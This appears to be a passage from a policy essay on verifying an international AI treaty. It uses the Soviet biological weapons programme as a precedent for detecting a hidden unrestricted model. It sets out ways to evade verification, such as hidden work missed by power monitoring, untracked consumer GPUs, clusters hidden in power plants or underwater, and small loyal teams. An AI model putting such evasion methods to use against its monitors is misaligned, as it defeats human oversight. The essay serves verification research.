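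Getting to the lower rows of the table would be very hard. Even on machines that B knows about, some work could escape notice. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a verifier with only power readings might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a machine's declared capacity. When they let the verifier rerun the declared work and added further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. Across 100,000 chips, that would still be the work of 5,900 chips, enough for about 23,600 agents.

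A could also use chips that nobody is counting. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer graphics chips from its analysis of verification, and Harack and colleagues note that the best ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A few dozen consumer graphics cards could hold a trillion weights, but would run the model slowly.

Whether B can accept 100 hidden agents depends on the attack it fears. A would need far more to control a large fleet of drones or to break into thousands of B's networks at once. But 100 agents would produce 432 million tokens a day, and an attack on one power grid may need fewer. The OpenAI models in the British tests broke into an undefended simulated network without human help.

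Like random sampling, attestation tells B little about whether U exists, because A would keep U off the clusters that B was watching. The more effectively attestation keeps U off the large clusters, the less B learns from not finding it there. Suppose B starts with a 20 per cent estimate that U exists, and thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that A, if it had U, would carelessly run it on an attested cluster. If a perfect attestation system then found nothing, B's estimate would fall only to about 19 per cent.

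These limits on U last only as long as A keeps sending reports. A could disconnect B's equipment and load U onto every chip it owns, enough to run 400,000 agents. Copying the weights to each cluster might take only 17 minutes. B would know at once that something had happened, because the reports would stop, but it might have less than an hour to respond.

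## The Soviet biological weapons programme: inspections, defectors and intelligence

If A keeps an unrestricted variant (U) on a disk in a safe, B cannot detect it by measuring A's machines, but B might learn about it from the person who put it there. The closest precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union ran it in breach of a treaty it had helped to write and hid it behind a civilian organisation. Other governments had no convincing account of it until the director of one of its institutes defected.

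The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and production of germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. Britain's draft had provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed that provision, according to a slide presentation from CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty, it declared that it had no biological weapons, although its leaders had secretly decided a few years earlier to build a much larger programme around genetic engineering.

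### A weapons programme with a civilian cover

In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, for the estimate that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons across several state bodies. By his figures, Biopreparat employed some 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers, and the defence ministry employed another 15,000 at five military institutes. By 1987 the complex could have made 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to.

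According to CISSM, the programme kept its purpose secret partly by giving its own staff different cover stories, known as "legends". The open legend was that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work really was civilian. Staff who could see there was more to it heard the closed legend, that they were developing defences against germ weapons. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially learned that the work was for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. Many others probably guessed, and Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand.

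*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the Soviet government classified its biological weapons programme even more highly than its nuclear weapons, because those weapons were legal. Probably only a few people on the military's General Staff knew about the programme.

A could also use a legend, and would have to make up less of it. Developers have a good reason to keep models that don't refuse requests, since they use them for safety testing, so A could tell the engineers who made U that it was for this purpose.

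### What Pasechnik and Alibek disclosed

The United States and Britain had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. Anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and by the mid-1980s American and British intelligence services had gathered a lot of other evidence. American officials protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the accusations were harming the treaty. Evidence from buildings and equipment couldn't settle the argument because, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

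In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The institute officially worked on vaccines and crop protection. According to The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik had expected to build a centre for basic research and understood its real purpose only once the laboratory was running. Officials then asked the institute to refine the process for producing a deadlier strain of plague. Pasechnik could tell the British what the programme was meant to produce, which institutes took part and how large it was.

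This persuaded American and British leaders to confront Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, as years of other intelligence had not. They formally protested in May 1990. Alibek took the draft Soviet denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who reportedly replied, "I know that none of what is written here is true." On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a memo about the programme, which the National Security Archive has posted in translation. According to CISSM, the memo mixed facts with disinformation, including a claim that the Americans were doing the same. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) recounts that Soviet leaders debated the cover-up and continued to rebuff the protests.

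Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992. As deputy director, he had seen more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik had. He had helped host Western visitors the year before and could confirm that Soviet officials had deceived them. Defectors can be wrong, though, and CISSM rejects Alibek's account of biological warheads for the SS-18, a long-range missile, because the work had stalled and American intelligence doesn't believe the weapon existed.

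A defector from A could bring better evidence than either scientist did. Models are easy to copy, which helps A hide U but also means that an engineer who wanted to expose it could carry a copy out in a coat pocket. B could then test whether the model is unrestricted by asking it to attack B's power grid.

### What the visits of 1991 to 1994 established

In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. Months of negotiation over the terms had given the Soviet side time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Vector, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, staff said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

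In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, now president of Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and ordered the programme to end. That September the three governments signed a joint statement that began the trilateral process and allowed visits to any non-military biological site at 24 hours' notice. Teams made four visits in October 1993 and January 1994, one of them a return to Obolensk. On the other three, to places they hadn't seen before, they found features that made little sense for civilian work, including hardened production buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

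The visits confirmed the defectors' accounts of the sites the teams saw. The teams found no weapon, and they couldn't establish whether the programme had ended because they never got into the military institutes. Zilinskas writes that these institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2016.

The visitors would have had trouble choosing the sites, let alone recognising the salt story as a lie, without the defectors' help. Insiders' testimony was the decisive evidence, and the inspections mostly corroborated it. In Iraq, inspectors who visited only the sites with declared material had also missed the hidden enrichment sites.

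The process stalled over reciprocity. Russia demanded visits in return, and its teams went to three American sites and one in Britain. Two of the four sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The episode alarmed American drug companies and helped lead the United States to reject a plan in 2001 to add inspections to the treaty. Russian negotiators also insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before anyone could visit a military site, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas. Western governments had other business with Russia that looked more likely to succeed. The last letter in the exchange, from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, went unanswered.

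Yeltsin complained at the time that he could not find out what was happening. CISSM suggests that he was either never serious or wholly incompetent, and names only four Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, as people who "know everything" about the programme in 1990. B should therefore be careful about relying on how sincere A's diplomats seem, because a foreign minister who promises that A has no U may believe it.

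American openness had also failed to reassure the Soviet Union. The United States gave up its biological weapons after 1969, destroyed its stocks in front of journalists, and in August 1972 showed Soviet officials round former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas reports that the KGB, the Soviet security service, continued to tell its own weapons scientists that the Americans had a secret programme. Similarly, an honest A could delete every copy of U and still be accused of keeping one.

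### How many people would know about a second model

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would have information about a violation. The table applies their list to U. Only the number of engineers for a full training run is based on published figures, which are the counts of "core contributors" named in the credits for GPT-4 (85), Llama 3 (222) and Gemini (712). The other numbers are rough guesses.

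| Who would be involved | Retrained copy of R | Full training run |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who order it | 2–5 | 5–20 |
| Researchers and engineers | 2–5 | 85–700 |
| Staff who run the machines | 1–5 | 20–100 |
| People who deceive the inspectors | 1–5 | 10–50 |
| Builders and suppliers | None | None at a declared site, hundreds at a hidden one |
| Total, without builders and suppliers | 6–20 | 120–870 |

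A saved checkpoint might need even fewer people than a retrained copy, perhaps one engineer and the official who gave the order.

The Soviet case allows a very crude estimate of what this difference is worth. If F clearance was as rare everywhere as at Vector, about 500 of the 70,000 people had it. From 1973 to 1989 that comes to 8,000 person-years of full knowledge, and it produced one major defector. At the same rate, the chance that at least one person defects is

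1 − e^(−people × years / 8,000)

For 10 people who keep the secret for five years, that is 0.6 per cent. For 300 people it is 17 per cent.

One defector is far too few to establish a rate. If all 70,000 people had guessed the truth, as Domaradski's remark implies, the rate per person would be 140 times lower, and even the team of 300 would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of a defection. Secrets would presumably leak more often from a country with a free press and open borders than they did from the Soviet Union. But whatever the rate per person, a team one-thirtieth the size would have roughly one-thirtieth as many leaks.

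The number of people who could reveal a violation may be shrinking, because Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the engineering. Data centres would still need builders and maintenance crews, so this change affects secrecy less at a hidden site than for an undeclared run inside a declared one.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

B can learn from A's people without waiting for one of them to defect. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to do this, and regard each as a separate layer of verification.

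The first is a formal whistleblower programme that A agrees to host. An engineer under surveillance can't safely email B, so A would regularly send its relevant staff, one at a time, to an office that B guards. Every visit would be the same length, so that A couldn't tell who had something to report. B could offer rewards and asylum, and discourage false reports by paying only for those it confirmed. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information.

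During the visit, the engineer would read the parts of A's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither government could see. This could catch an undeclared training run even if A had told everyone a cover story. Someone who spent March fixing crashed chips on a large run may not know that the model was U, but will notice that the declaration omits the run. If U were instead a retrained copy, the declaration would probably look right to everyone except the few people who made the copy.

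Interviews, the second method, rely on people giving something away by accident. B's experts would ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for inconsistent answers. At Vector, technicians and managers gave conflicting answers about smallpox. Conspirators can rehearse their answers, which is much easier for six people than for three hundred. A might also leave important people off the list of employees. B could compare the list with published papers and social media, and any substitute A sent would have to know the job well enough to answer questions about it.

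The third method, national intelligence, needs no permission from A. It includes recruiting informants, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Breaking into the right computer might be the only way to find U's file without help from anyone in A, provided the computer was connected to a network. But intelligence is the hardest evidence to show to a third country, because doing so may expose the source.

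Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state can counter whistleblowers by keeping the organisation small. This is difficult for a full training run, but takes A little effort if it is only making a copy.

### Searching for hidden data centres

If A trained U from scratch at a secret site, B could look for the site. Wasil and colleagues describe methods B could use without A's consent, and how A might defeat each. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect heat, but A could build underground and pump the heat into a lake. Unusual power use may reveal a large cluster, unless A puts it inside a power plant. Customs and bank records show who is buying chips, but A could make its own chips or buy through shell companies.

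A can best hide its chips at a site that already uses a lot of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) finds that the largest such hosts could conceal 20,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts. A cluster of about 2,000 chips needs 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand sites are big enough for that to be under a fifth of their load, so B would have a list of sites to inspect. A could divide the chips into groups of 16, which are nearly invisible on a power meter. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 130 hosts, each with its own managers and electricians who might reveal the chips.

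*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a more unusual hiding place, the seabed. A finished site with the power of 100,000 H100 chips might escape detection completely, but satellite monitoring of cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would be much more likely to detect its construction. Large training runs also currently need a lot of hands-on repairs, which are very hard to do underwater.

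Searching for buildings will get harder. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state that had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts, and link several of them for training. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years the same computation would need only about 1.5 megawatts. The report recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, but this is difficult for chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them and estimates that most of the others are probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. A would need only a thousand of those for four hours to retrain R.

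### Challenge inspections and managed access

If B suspects a particular warehouse, it could demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place that A hasn't declared. A will worry about what else the inspectors might see. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host may cover equipment or keep inspectors out of some rooms as long as it answers their question in another way.

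This could work fairly well at a suspected data centre. B's inspectors could count racks and measure the power supply while A kept the screens covered. A couldn't easily remove 5,000 chips and their cooling in 24 hours, although it could remove a disk within minutes.

The trilateral visits also show how a host can abuse the rules. Each side could visit only four sites, and two of the Russian plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations. Russia defined a "site" by its legal owner and would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another place on their list. B should define a site as everything inside its perimeter fence, and write into the treaty that an unexplained refusal counts as a breach.

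Better technology could reduce what inspectors learn by accident. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that a human inspector remembers whatever they see, whereas the two states can check an inspection program line by line to make sure it keeps only the answer. Daley is less optimistic about the overall effect, because better analysis also lets B use harmless-looking data to infer more about A, such as how quickly A could mobilise its chips for war. A would then restrict the data, which would make B less sure that A was complying, and B would ask for more access.

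These conflicts are worst where B most wants to look. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that five years of serious effort would improve verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited", because detailed rules face severe political as well as technical challenges. Russia let foreigners into its vaccine plants but not its military institutes, and A would probably keep its air force closed too.

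### Three searches and a shared blind spot

B can still combine several imperfect searches. Suppose that if U exists, interviews and whistleblowers have a 50 per cent chance of revealing it, national intelligence 40 per cent, and inspections of suspected sites 30 per cent. All these figures are illustrative. If the searches are independent, meaning that failure of one doesn't make failure of the others more likely, the chance that all three miss U is

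0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

Together the three find U 79 per cent of the time, although none finds it more than half the time alone. If all three find nothing, B's estimate of the probability that U exists falls, by Bayes' rule, from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Now suppose that 50 of every 100 such variants are stored copies known to three or four loyal people, and that none of the searches can find them. Interviews still find 50 variants in 100, which are now all the variants that can be found. Intelligence still finds 40 and inspections 30, but the interviews have already found all of these. The three searches together therefore find 50 per cent instead of 79, and a clean result leaves B's estimate at 11 per cent.

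The Soviet investigation had a blind spot like this. Both defectors came from Biopreparat, and so did nearly all the other people who later described the programme. The visits, too, were to non-military sites. The defectors' accounts and the visits agreed, but neither could show what the military institutes were doing, and twenty more visits to Biopreparat wouldn't have changed that. To reduce a shared blind spot, B needs a search that fails for different reasons, such as an informant in the small unit that would have to load U onto A's drones.

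### Three inspections or seven

The engineers can't determine whether 5 per cent is good enough. Daley illustrates this with the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt, and how much spying, a government could accept.

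If each inspection had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a cheat (an invented figure), three inspections would catch a cheat 27 per cent of the time and seven would do so 52 per cent of the time. The calculation doesn't establish whether either chance is high enough.

Opponents of the ban could also exploit the remaining doubt. A state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, so critics could assume that it would work well and call the ban unverifiable. Someone in B's parliament could make the same argument about the disk in the safe, and would have a stronger case, because hiding a disk doesn't require excavating a cavity.

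*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* also calls the detection goal largely a political decision and suggests basing it on how the evader sees the risks and rewards. Suppose A values a secret U at 10 and would lose 40 if B exposed it. A search should then deter A if A believes it has more than a 25 per cent chance of success, even though B would still have a lot of doubt. But if A thinks ten loyal people have only a 0.6 per cent chance of giving the secret away, B would have to threaten a loss of about 1,600 to deter it.

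The 1963 talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that states signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed inspectors. A and B could make a similar bargain that limits large new training runs, which B has some chance of detecting, but leaves out stored copies. A could then keep U without breaking any rule.
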